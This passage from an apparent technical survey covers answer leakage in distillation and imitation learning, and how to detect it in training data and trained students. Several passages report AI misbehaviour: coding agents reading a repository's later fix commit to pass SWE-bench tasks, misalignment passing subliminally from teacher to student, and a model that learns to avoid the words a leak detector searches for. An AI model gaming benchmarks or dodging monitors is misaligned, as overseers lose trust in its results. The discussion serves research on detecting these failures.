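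Video games provide a natural version of de Haan and colleagues' planted digit. Some players broadcast their games with a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, and the buttons in the picture light up as the player presses them. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, collected such videos from more than 1,000 games and trained a network to read the player's actions from the picture. It got 96% of button states right. They then masked the controller in all 40,000 hours of video before training the game-playing model, so that this model could not read the actions from the picture. They report no run without the mask, so the size of this leak is also unknown.

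### Orders that follow from a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. A doctor who suspects it orders blood cultures, a lactic acid test and antibiotics, which go into the patient's record. A model that reads the record can learn that patients with these orders often have sepsis, but a warning based on them comes too late to help because the doctor already suspects it. Unlike a reference solution, the orders are still available when a hospital uses the model. But if doctors began to wait for the model's alert before ordering anything, the orders would depend on the model, as the brake light does.

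The best-studied case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a medical records software company. As of May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. Evaluations usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside evaluations of version 1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

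Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of version 1's performance came from predictions made after doctors had acted. At the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, so the model gave no useful early warning there. But the drop does not prove that the model relied on the doctors' orders, because the restriction also removes everything else that entered the record after that point, including worsening vital signs. Proving that it relied on the orders would require hiding them and keeping the rest of the record.

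Version 1's alerts also came late elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. An alert appeared at some point in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, but the model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Version 2, which each health system trains on its own records, does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compares version 2's usual AUROC with one measured against clinicians' recognition of sepsis, as shown by their orders for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

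| Health system | Usual AUROC | AUROC against clinicians' recognition | Median warning before recognition (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 |

(The warning times include only patients whom the model correctly flagged.)

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied Kamran and colleagues' approach to version 2 in 198,494 hospital visits. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores, so they could not affect the orders for cultures and antibiotics. Keeping only predictions from before those orders did not lower the AUROC under two definitions of sepsis and lowered it slightly under a third.

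This is less reassuring than it looks, because the first two definitions time the onset of sepsis partly by the culture or antibiotics. If the main evaluation already stopped at onset, the restriction had little left to remove. The small drop occurred under the only definition that times onset by the patient's condition alone.

Using the first lactic acid order as a stricter cut-off lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model. But the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and this measure tends to be higher when sepsis is more common among the patients compared. A change in the group of patients could explain both results. If the stricter analysis compared mainly patients ill enough to need the test, sepsis would be more common among them and harder to distinguish from other serious illness. In the same study, the AUROC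 was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, with no cut-off.

The labels depend on doctors' decisions whatever cut-off is chosen. Under Sepsis-3 as these studies compute it, a patient who had no cultures or antibiotics because no doctor suspected infection does not count as having sepsis. The model therefore partly learns to predict what doctors will do, even if its inputs contain no trace of their decisions.

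### Pen marks around a mole

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing or removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition* (Winkler, Fink et al., 2019) tested whether a commercial classifier responded to the ink, using images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without marks.

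| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without marks | 22 | 17 |
| With marks | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the marks | 23 | 3 |

False alarms more than tripled when the ink was present. This is stronger evidence than the drop in the sepsis scores, because the patients and moles were the same and the moles themselves looked almost identical in the images. But the researchers tested only a finished classifier. They did not train a second one on images without marks, so they could not show how much the ink in the training data had worsened its performance.

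In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues later blacked out the lesions and trained networks on what was left. The networks still classified the images far better than chance, so the surroundings must contain clues to the diagnosis other than ink.

### Repositories that contain the later fix

A test for coding agents usually starts from a real bug in a public project. The agent receives the project as it was before the repair and has to fix the bug. If the agent's copy includes the whole version history, it also contains the later fix. In September 2025, users of SWE-bench, a widely used test of this kind, reported that some agents had listed the full history and found the commit that solved their task. This is benchmark contamination under Angulo and colleagues' broad definition.

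Xiaomi's technical report on its model MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) describes the same flaw in reinforcement learning, where a model can earn its reward by reading the fix in later commits. The obvious risk is that the model learns to search a project's history for a fix even when nobody has fixed the bug yet.

A developer might also train a student on an agent's successful sessions, which would include every session that found the fix, because those pass the tests. The student would then learn either to search for a commit that will not exist or, if the developer removed the search from the record, to write the correct patch without having diagnosed the bug. A record edited this way closely resembles an answer-conditioned chain. Neither the SWE-bench report nor Xiaomi's compares students trained on sessions with and without the later commits, so the harm to an imitating student is still a prediction.

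### From a case to an estimate

The screenshots, medical records and repositories are good evidence that ordinary data collection can record a decision along with its circumstances. The pen marks also show that a finished system can respond to such a trace. But researchers write up the leaks they happen to notice, so these cases cannot show how common leaks are. Measuring how much a leak harms performance requires a comparison like de Haan and colleagues'. The makers of the screenshot datasets sensibly removed the trace before training, so there is no measurement of its effect.

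### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Teacher output can also carry traces unrelated to a problem's answer. In the owl experiment, a student picked up its teacher's favourite animal from sequences of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues report a more worrying version in *Subliminal Learning*, their 2025 summary of this work. They had a misaligned teacher, meaning one inclined to harmful behaviour, write chains of reasoning for mathematics problems. They kept only the chains that reached the correct answer and contained nothing objectionable. The student trained on those chains still became misaligned, and the control students did not.

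The researchers could not find the trait by reading the data, and language models asked to look for it did not detect it reliably. The signal seems specific to the model, because numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5.

Their theorem explains only part of this, because it covers a single training step in which the student learns from the teacher's exact output probabilities. In the language-model experiments, the student took many steps and learned from sampled text that the researchers had filtered.

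The student may also be learning something less specific than a preference for owls. In the discussion below the summary, the researchers say that students trained on owl numbers may come to like other birds more too, and that their attempt to transmit a tendency to seek wealth failed. A reader who repeated the experiment found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did. Part of the effect may therefore be that the student is more likely to write the word "owl".

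Changing the base model distinguishes subliminal transfer of a trait from a leaked answer. A teacher from a different family seems to prevent subliminal transfer, which leaves nothing visible to delete. Answer-conditioned chains, however, harmed Qwen3-8B even when unrelated models had written them, because the fault was in the visible text.

### Memorised answers in a teacher's probabilities

Some hidden signals do contain answers. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small teacher network on points with random labels from three classes, so that it could only memorise them. They then trained a student on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%. When the student saw only the correct classes, it scored about 30%, which is roughly chance. When it saw the teacher's probabilities for each class, known as soft labels, it scored about 50%.

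A linear classifier with two classes shows how this is possible. Let w be the teacher's weights and x an example. The teacher's probability p for the first class satisfies

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w · x,

so each soft label gives the student one linear equation about the weights. If the teacher has 1,600 weights, 1,600 independent examples determine all of them. The student can then reproduce the teacher's answer to any example, including the ones it memorised. A plain class label reveals only whether w · x is positive or negative, which is far less informative.

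The researchers found similar leakage in small transformers that had memorised part of an addition table, where numbers wrap round at 113. The effect depended on the temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's probabilities when raised. At a high temperature, students given enough soft labels got every memorised sum right, including those left out of their own training data, but did no better than the teacher on sums that neither had seen. At a low temperature, soft labels are almost the same as plain ones, so the students stopped depending on the teacher and, with enough data, could learn the rule of addition that the teacher had missed.

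The student stores these leaked answers in its weights, so it still has them when deployed and does not learn to rely on an input that later disappears. The more likely problem is indirect benchmark contamination. If a teacher had memorised a test, its student might score too well on questions that never appeared in the student's own training data. The experiments used small networks and students that resembled their teachers, so they do not show how much a large language model would pass on in this way.

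### Imitating a flawed teacher for too long

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, ask whether a student can get closer to its teacher while getting worse at the task. Normally nobody can measure this because the ideal distribution of responses is unknown, so the researchers used a model with 3 billion parameters, which they called the oracle, to define it. In their main experiment, on summarising news articles, they briefly trained a smaller teacher and a still smaller student on the oracle's responses. They then trained the student on the teacher's output for 50 passes over 200,000 prompts. After each stage, they used new prompts to measure how far the student was from the teacher and from the oracle.

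With one fixed response per prompt, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but it got closer to the oracle only at first and then moved away. The researchers call this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. It did not occur in the first one to three passes through the data, or when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every pass.

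Spreading the same number of responses over fewer prompts made the problem worse, and adding a second or third response to every prompt made it milder. The distance from teacher to student provided a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. Plotted on logarithmic scales, it followed a straight line with fresh data, but with fixed data it left that line when the hacking began.

Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, because the student was still approaching the teacher on prompts outside its training data. But the name overstates the role of the teacher's flaws. A student that received fresh responses learned from the same flawed teacher for just as long and did not drift away from the oracle, so repetition of a limited set of responses must be at least part of the cause. The teachers and students were T5 models with at most 800 million parameters, and 50 passes is far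 more than the few that the researchers found harmless.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments with on-policy self-distillation, leakage kept rising even though the student wrote new text at every step. Fresh data therefore does not remove the problem of a leaked answer.

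## Checking the training data for leaks

A developer who finds a leak before training avoids the cost of training a student that learns the wrong thing. Most pipelines for model-written examples already discard every chain with a wrong final answer, but this filter cannot find a leaked answer.

In the bookshop problem, the filter checks that the chain ends in $75, and a writer that starts from $75 will almost always end there. Filtering can therefore raise the share of leaked chains. Suppose half of the attempts come from a prompt that includes the answer, and 98% of these end correctly, compared with 60% of the others. Filtering then raises the share of leaked chains from 50% to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.30) ≈ 62%.

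Checking whether each step is correct would not help much either. The opening statement that the total should be $75 is true, and so are the sums that follow. The fault is that nothing before the opening statement supports it.

### Recording what was available and when

The most direct check is to look up what the teacher and the recording contained at the time of the decision. The developer records when each input's value became available and excludes any that came after the decision. *Leakage in data mining* argues that developers can avoid leaks with a specific approach to data management followed by a "learn-predict separation", which excludes from training any information the model could not legitimately have when it makes a prediction.

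Checking for leaks takes planning because ordinary databases overwrite old values. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (2016) notes that a data warehouse usually holds the best current information on each customer, not what the company knew on a given day. Suppose a bank trains a student model on its loan officers' decisions from March, and staff filled in a "phone number verified" field in April, but only for approved customers. Without a date, that field looks just like the ones the officers had in March. Elder Research recommends date-stamping records and archiving the whole collection at regular intervals, since reconstructing an earlier state later is extremely difficult.

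The best evidence that such records matter comes from political science. Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had shared their complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method. Fixing the leaks eliminated the advantage in three of the papers and shrank it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

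By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers affected by leakage, in 30 fields. To catch such leaks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a sheet of 21 questions, including an argument for why each input is legitimate. They report that the sheet would have exposed all four leaks they tried it on, but they already knew about those leaks. Three of the four came from how researchers had filled in missing values. Only one came from inputs that stood in for the outcome, which is the kind closest to a leaked decision. A wrong answer on the sheet can also give reviewers false confidence, and they cannot check it without the code and data.

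A rule that only excludes inputs recorded after the decision would miss the brake lamp, because the lamp shows what the driver's foot was doing one step earlier. The developer also has to ask what will produce each input once the student is in use. In this case, the student's own braking will turn on the lamp. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) similarly warns that clinical models need more than the usual "no time machine rule". A doctor's order for a sepsis test can precede the model's alert and still make the alert redundant. The time of the decision can also be uncertain. A screen recording shows when a person clicked a button, but the person chose the button before moving the pointer.

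For chains of reasoning, the important record is the writer's prompt. It is easy to save, and Lee and colleagues released the exact prompts and generation details for every chain. But many developers train on text that someone else generated, and if the prompts are missing, checking dates won't recover them. Developers also can't tell from a saved prompt how much harm to expect. When the writer could see the answer, the loss in Lee and colleagues' study ranged from 0.7 to 16.2 points, depending on what the prompt asked for.

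### Predicting the action from one suspect input

Without such records, a developer can still measure how much a suspect input reveals about the label. They can train a small model to predict the label from that input alone, then compare its score with the score from guessing. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline.

The method became well known in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that interesting inference should depend on both sentences, so a model that reads only the hypothesis should do badly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did well without the premise, because the crowd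 workers who wrote the hypotheses had left traces of the label. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote as a contradiction that she was *not* taking money for them, and another wrote an undecided case by adding that she wanted to provide for her family. According to *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a stronger classifier reached 70.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Guessing among the three labels would give about a third.

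A model's accuracy when given only one input shows how informative that input is, but not whether it is a leak, because legitimate inputs are informative too. In the traffic-light recording, always predicting "brake" is right on 59 of the 99 steps after the first (60%). A model given only the brake lamp is right on 98 (99%), and a model given only the traffic light is right on all 99. A developer who deleted the input with the highest accuracy would therefore remove the traffic light, which is the only thing the driver was responding to, and keep the brake lamp, which is the leak.

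On the step where the driver changes from brake to throttle, the lamp gives the wrong action and the light gives the right one. Scoring each input only on steps where the action changes would therefore tell them apart, if the recordings contain more than one such step. This works for a leaked previous action but not for every leak. For example, a pointer already resting on the next button would also give the right action on those steps.

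Some commercial software automates the basic test. *Target Leakage*, a page by H2O.ai, describes a tool that fits a simple model to each important input and reports those with unusually high scores as potential leaks. Someone still has to decide which of these inputs are legitimate, and Kapoor and Narayanan say this takes knowledge of the problem. One leak can also hide another. Elder Research describes projects that needed seven rounds of checking because the best variable in each round turned out to contain information from the future. Each round takes little computing time, so most of the effort is expert attention.

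A high score also doesn't mean that a student with the full input will take the shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that natural language inference models still used the premise even though the shortcut was available. Only testing the trained student can show whether it relies on the suspect input.

A low score does not rule out a leak either, because some leaks appear only when two inputs are read together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* shows this with a planted code that reveals the label only to a model that reads both sentences. It also reports a natural example. Adding one word of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only classifier raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

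In the copycat problem, two successive camera frames together reveal the previous action, but neither does alone, so a tool that tests one frame at a time would miss the leak.

### Comparing chains written with and without the answer

When a model writes the training chains, the answer can leak in through the model's prompt, which leaves a trace in the text. Lee and colleagues developed a test for this trace that a developer can run before training. A model writes chains for the same problems with and without the answer in its prompt. The developer finds where each chain first states the final answer, calculates the answer-first rate for each set, and subtracts the rate without the answer from the rate with it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 20.8 points higher with the answer in the prompt.

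The comparison has to use the same problems because easy problems produce early answers even without a leak. It also needs a fairly large sample. If the chains are independent, a 20.8-point rise measured on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 13 points. With Lee and colleagues' 935 problems, the margin is about 4 points.

Across eight models, the rise in the answer-first rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy that students later lost by training on the answer-conditioned chains. A straight line through the eight points is approximately

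loss = 1.06 × rise − 1,

with both in percentage points, so a developer could simply expect to lose about one point of accuracy for each point of rise. That rule would have been wrong by 2.2 points on average for these models.

Lee and colleagues also recorded predictions for four models before evaluating the students, using a line fitted to the models they had already tested.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
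|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 |

All four predictions were slightly too low, but they put the models in the right order. This is better evidence than the correlation, since nobody could have adjusted the line to fit the results. Lee and colleagues also note that every loss fell within the predicted band, but the band extends about 9 points either way, so for the DeepSeek model it included a loss of zero. When they repeated the Qwen3-1.7B comparison with four times as many problems, the loss was 24.8 points instead of 29.8. This is very close to the prediction, but it also shows that a single result can move by 5 points.

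Eight models is still a small sample, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Models that started with higher accuracy also tended to lose more (a correlation of 0.76). This could have produced the pattern by itself, but the correlation was still 0.91 after Lee and colleagues controlled for starting accuracy. They count four model families, but these overlap, because some of the DeepSeek models build on Qwen and another builds on Llama, as Nemotron does. Phi-4-reasoning had by far the largest rise, 45.5 points, and could have tested the line at its extreme, where the predicted loss was 47.4. However, its two students gave a final answer on only 3 and 31 of 500 problems.

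The line may not hold when the prompt changes instead of the model. With Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction, Qwen3-8B's answer-first rate rose 9.4 points to 36.0%. The line predicts a loss of about 9 points, but the student lost 4.3. The line could also underestimate the loss, because an instruction to hold the answer back lowers the answer-first rate directly, even if the answer still guides the reasoning. Peng and colleagues' steering measure suggested that the answer can guide the reasoning even more strongly under such an instruction. Chains that state the answer late also pass the answer-first test, but Lee and colleagues' students trained on them still lost 8.6 points.

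The test is also hardest to apply to the problems where developers most want it, those the model can't solve without seeing the answer. If the model can solve a problem unaided, the developer can simply train on that solution. Pipelines such as STaR show the answer for problems the model has failed, so there is no correct answer-blind chain to compare with. A developer can measure the rise on solved problems and assume that it carries over, but Lee and colleagues' predictions do not test that assumption. The test is more useful for choosing between models or prompts when some chains must come from a writer that sees the answer.

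### Searching for copied text

When the hidden material is longer than a number, a developer can search the examples for pieces of it. Lee and colleagues did this for 379 programming problems, checking whether each reasoning chain contained a verbatim fragment of the reference program. In the first 20% of the reasoning, 13.0% of the answer-conditioned chains and 1.3% of the answer-blind ones contained a fragment. Over the whole chain, the figures were 92.1% and 12.2%.

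The tenfold difference near the start is good evidence that the writer copied, but searching only that part misses 87% of the leaked chains. Searching the whole chain finds most of them but also flags about one in eight answer-blind chains, presumably because two programmers solving the same short exercise often write the same line.

In mathematics, searching the whole chain for the answer would not reveal a leak, because nearly every correct chain states the final number somewhere. In Lee and colleagues' data, at least 918 of the 935 chains in each set did. A leak can be detected only from where the answer appears, and a narrow search window works better than a wide one. Within the first 1,000 characters, 42.0% of the answer-conditioned chains stated the answer, compared with 12.2% of the answer-blind ones.

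These rates describe whole sets of chains and are much less useful for picking out individual leaked chains, especially when leaks are rare. The last column below gives the share of flagged chains that would actually be leaked if 10% of a dataset were answer-conditioned.

| Sign | Answer-conditioned chains flagged | Answer-blind chains flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in first 20% (mathematics) | 47.4% | 26.6% | 17% |
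| Answer in first 1,000 characters (mathematics) | 42.0% | 12.2% | 28% |
| Program fragment in first 20% (code) | 13.0% | 1.3% | 53% |
| Program fragment anywhere (code) | 92.1% | 12.2% | 46% |

If a developer deleted the flagged chains in mathematics, most of them would be sound. That may be acceptable when new chains are easy to generate, but the deletions would also remove many easy problems, where an early answer is normal. In code, about half of the flags would be correct, which is accurate enough for choosing which chains a person should read.

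Searches for exact text take little compute, but they need the reference answer and miss reworded copies. For example, a model can copy a program's method but rename every variable. Toshniwal and colleagues had similar trouble filtering out copied answers.

### Phrase lists, readers and model judges

A writer may also refer openly to material that the student will not have, as when Yang and colleagues' model mentioned a "reference solution". Developers can look for such references by searching for phrases from a list, reading the examples, or asking another model to judge them.

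*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts meant to prevent these references. The task is to read a set of related papers and propose a new research idea. During training, the writer also receives criteria taken from a real paper that built on the same work, such as the gap it identified. The student receives only the earlier papers. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote 50 proposals, five for each of ten problems. Chen and colleagues searched for leaks using a list of phrases like "the rubric says", checked the formatting tags and read every proposal themselves. A model judge scored only how many of the hidden criteria each proposal met.

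| How the prompt presents the criteria | Proposals flagged (of 50) | Hidden criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no precautions | 50 | 83.6% |
| As the model's own knowledge | 0 | 100% |
| As single keywords | 0 | 52.2% |
| As qualities of a good proposal | 2 | 100% |
| For checking and revising a first draft | 2 (both false alarms) | 100% |
| Through stages of exploring and reflecting | 2 (both false alarms) | 95.5% |
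| As weights only, without their content | 1 | 70.1% |

The phrase list raised seven flags across the six cautious prompts, and four of them were false. The false flags came from the word "criterion", which the proposals used in its ordinary academic sense. Once open references become rare, a person therefore needs to check the phrase list's flags. Fifty proposals are also too few to show that a prompt is safe. Finding no leaks in 50 independent examples is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, or roughly 800 of the 14,183 examples in a corpus the size of Chen and colleagues'.

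They conclude that careful prompting reliably prevents the copying of information, but their search tested something narrower. The prompt that presented the criteria as the model's own knowledge rewrote each one as an observation the model had already made from its reading. The proposals met all the criteria without mentioning any of them. The hidden content was still there without its label, much as an answer-conditioned chain can use the answer without disclosing that it was provided.

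Measuring word overlap with the reference idea would not have exposed the problem either. The prompt with no precautions had the lowest overlap score (0.147), even though every proposal written under it leaked openly. The prompt that presented the criteria as the model's own knowledge scored 0.193.

Qwen3-8B still improved after self-distillation on these proposals, meeting 16.3% of the criteria for new sets of papers, up from 10.9%. With the criteria in view, it had met 100%. The two figures come from different problems, and the new ones may have been graded more strictly. Even so, the gap suggests that much of what made the training proposals good was information the student could not work out.

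A model judge can look for hints that a list of phrases would miss. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a student model attempts a problem up to ten times and a teacher model comments on each failure. The teacher must not reveal the answer, although in some runs it can see the answer or the full solution. The study covers feedback during use, but developers also train models on such conversations, and the same leak would matter there.

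In the audit, a judge received the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and decided whether the reply gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial. It covered olympiad mathematics and a set of language puzzles, with one student and a range of teachers. The judge flagged no more than 5% of replies for any teacher, and fewer when the teacher had not seen the answer.

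The teachers without access are the nearest thing to a measure of false alarms, since they had nothing confidential to reveal. They may still have solved the problem and told the student the result, which the judge could reasonably flag. Cupiał and colleagues report no comparison with human readers, so the number of leaks that the judge missed is unknown, and that number matters a great deal. The true share of leaks is

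(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the judge flags 5% of replies and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it detects 60% of real leaks, about 7% of replies contain a leak. If it detects only 20% of them, about 21% do.

A low leak rate per reply can also add up to a high rate per conversation. A student that fails nine times receives nine replies, and if each has an independent 5% chance of giving the answer away, the chance that at least one does so is 37%. In a related test on the language puzzles, showing teachers the answer raised the share of problems that students solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. Better hints may account for much of this rise, but we cannot rule out from the audit that leaks caused a large part of it.

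Running a judge takes one model call per example. A developer can measure its detection rate by planting replies that leak the answer, some openly and some by paraphrase. Without that test, a low flag rate may only mean that the judge misses most leaks.

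## Testing a trained student for copying

Checks on the training data can show that a student could have learned to use a leak, but not that it did. To find that out, a developer has to test the student, most directly by changing the suspect input and seeing whether the student's behaviour changes with it.

### Deleting, randomising and reversing the suspect input

In the driving example, a developer could black out the brake lamp, switch it on and off at random, or reverse its signal. Blacking it out is the simplest change but the hardest to interpret, because the student has never seen a dashboard with a blacked-out patch and may drive badly for that reason alone. Images with a random or reversed lamp still look ordinary.

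Suppose a developer trains one student on the original recordings and another on the same recordings with the lamp edited to flash at random, so that the lamp is useless for prediction. The first student learns to copy the lamp, and the second learns to read the traffic light with a 3% error rate. The developer then tests both on a held-out recording of 60 braking steps and 40 accelerating steps, starting from the second step.

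| Student | Lamp as recorded | Lamp at random |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the working lamp | 99% | 50% |
| Trained with the random lamp | 97% | 97% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the wrong student. Randomising the lamp lowers the first student's score by 49 points and leaves the second student's unchanged, so all 49 points come from what the first student learned about the lamp. The second student is needed for comparison because an edit can lower any student's score. If the second student's score had also fallen, from 97% to 90%, only 42 of the 49 points would count as evidence of copying.

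Reversing the lamp separates the two explanations further. If the edit merely disrupted the student, its accuracy would fall towards 50%, whereas a student that copies the lamp would get only one of the 99 steps right.

These tests measure reliance, which isn't always harmful. A driving policy can rely heavily on its own speed and still drive well. To measure harm, the developer has to let both students drive. When they do, the copier never leaves the traffic light and is right on 60 of 100 steps, while the other student is right on about 97. Park and colleagues found both reliance and harm in their experiment with the score display in Pong.

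A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Name the suspect input and write down what a copying student would do when it changes.
2. Train two students on the same examples with the same settings, one with the input intact and one with it randomised. Repeat both with several random seeds.
3. Test both students with the input intact, randomised and reversed. Include many cases in which the input suggests the wrong decision.
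4. Let both students act on their own and compare the results.
5. Run the same tests on a student trained with a deliberately planted leak, such as de Haan and colleagues' digit. If the tests miss that leak, a negative result for the real one means little.

The samples have to be fairly large because the comparison combines the errors of four scores. With 100 independent trials per cell and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the final difference is about 20 points. With 400 trials per cell, it is about 10 points. Differences between training runs add further error.

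When retraining is too expensive, a developer can still test their existing student by changing its input, as Chuang and colleagues did when they froze the earlier camera frames. The result is harder to interpret without a second student for comparison.

### When the teacher saw the answer

If the answer leaked through the teacher, the student's input contains no answer to remove. The developer has to change the training instead, for example by giving the same teacher no solution or a solution to an unrelated problem.

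A partial test may also be possible without retraining. In the bookshop problem, where the right total is $75, the developer could begin the student's response with "The total should be $65" and let the student continue. A student that has learned to treat early answers as known should produce reasoning that ends at $65 more often than an answer-blind student, or than the same model before training. The comparison is essential because any model may follow a confident opening. This test is a suggestion based on Ortega and colleagues' analysis of self-delusion, not an established method.

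### Held-out error and performance in use

Low error on held-out examples with poor performance in use is a classic sign of copying. Ordinary distribution shift can produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the student is copying.

A more informative test is to add or remove one source of information and see whether prediction and performance change in opposite directions, as they did in the Grand Theft Auto study and in Wen and colleagues' Hopper experiment. Predicting the student's next action from its past actions can then help show whether it is repeating itself.

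Closed-loop tests can also miss a shortcut that happens to work in the test, as steering towards the next target point often did in CARLA. The test therefore has to include situations where the shortcut leads to the wrong decision.

For language models, the equivalent of a closed-loop test is to let the student write its own solutions. This costs far less than a road test, so developers have little reason to rely on the loss alone. If the writer of the held-out chains saw the answer, a student would get a lower loss for predicting the same early answers that the developer is trying to detect.

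### Counting references to hidden material

Yang and colleagues' student referred to a solution it could not see more often as training went on. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, looked for similar references in agent tasks and found no such rise.

One task was τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service in which the agent uses software tools to look up and change orders. The privileged information was given as hints taken from successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. One kind of hint listed the tool calls with all their details, another gave only the names of the tools, and the third was a summary written by the model in training. In the main method, a single model acts as teacher and student. It attempts the task with the hint in its prompt, and training then makes the successful actions more likely when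 the prompt includes the hint, when it doesn't, or in both cases.

The researchers counted a run as leaking if any of the agent's messages contained one of ten words or phrases, such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information". When the prompt included a hint, the share of leaking runs rose during training for all three kinds of hint, but it did not meaningfully rise over 300 training steps when Qwen3-8B acted without hints.

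This result may differ from Yang and colleagues' because of the task. An agent that needs a customer's ID can ask for an email address and look the ID up, so it can often recover what the hint contained. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded the model for completing the task, whereas plain self-distillation only rewards agreement with the teacher. The agent's performance supports the reassuring reading, since without hints Qwen3-8B completed 30% to 31% of new retail tasks after this training, compared with 24% after reinforcement learning alone.

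The word count is weaker evidence than the task scores. In their final runs, the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every listed word, which gave those models an incentive to avoid the words the detector searches for. In one trace from the travel-planning task, the model wrote "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically". A student that did this without saying so would pass the word-count test. The penalty also reduced the references without changing performance, which suggests the words themselves do little harm.

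Small tests can miss rare references too. If references were as rare as the unsupported answers that Wu and colleagues counted (37 per 10,000 responses), one pass through the 115 held-out retail tasks would contain 0.4 references on average.

Counts of references seem most useful for comparing versions of the same training method. When Yang and colleagues varied how much of the teacher's distribution reached the student, the versions that produced more references also lost accuracy faster. A developer should also count references in the model before training and in a student whose teacher saw an unrelated solution, because the phrase can be a matter of style.

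### Detecting which problems a student trained on

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) applied it to students whose teachers had access to reference solutions.

The attacker starts with a problem and its solution, and samples eight responses from the student with both in the prompt. The attacker then calculates how probable each token of these responses is when the prompt contains only the problem. Eight reference models, which went through the same kind of training on other problems, provide the comparison:

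gap = log S(v) − log R(v),

where S(v) is the student's probability for the token and R(v) is the highest probability that any reference model gives it. If the student gives a token 0.6 and the best reference model gives it 0.4, the gap is 0.41. If the figures are 0.3 and 0.5, the gap is −0.51, which the method multiplies by 0.04 to get −0.02. The final score is the average over all tokens and responses.

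Negative gaps get so little weight because the student is compared with the best of eight models at each token. In one mathematics experiment, it beat the best model on only 7% of tokens. In a plain average, the other tokens would outweigh those few.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on 512 problems that the student had trained on and 512 that it had not. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-1.7B, where 0.5 is chance:

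| Training step | Self-distillation | Distillation from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.594 | 0.726 |
| 50 | 0.657 | 0.809 |
| 75 | 0.687 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.699 | 0.877 |

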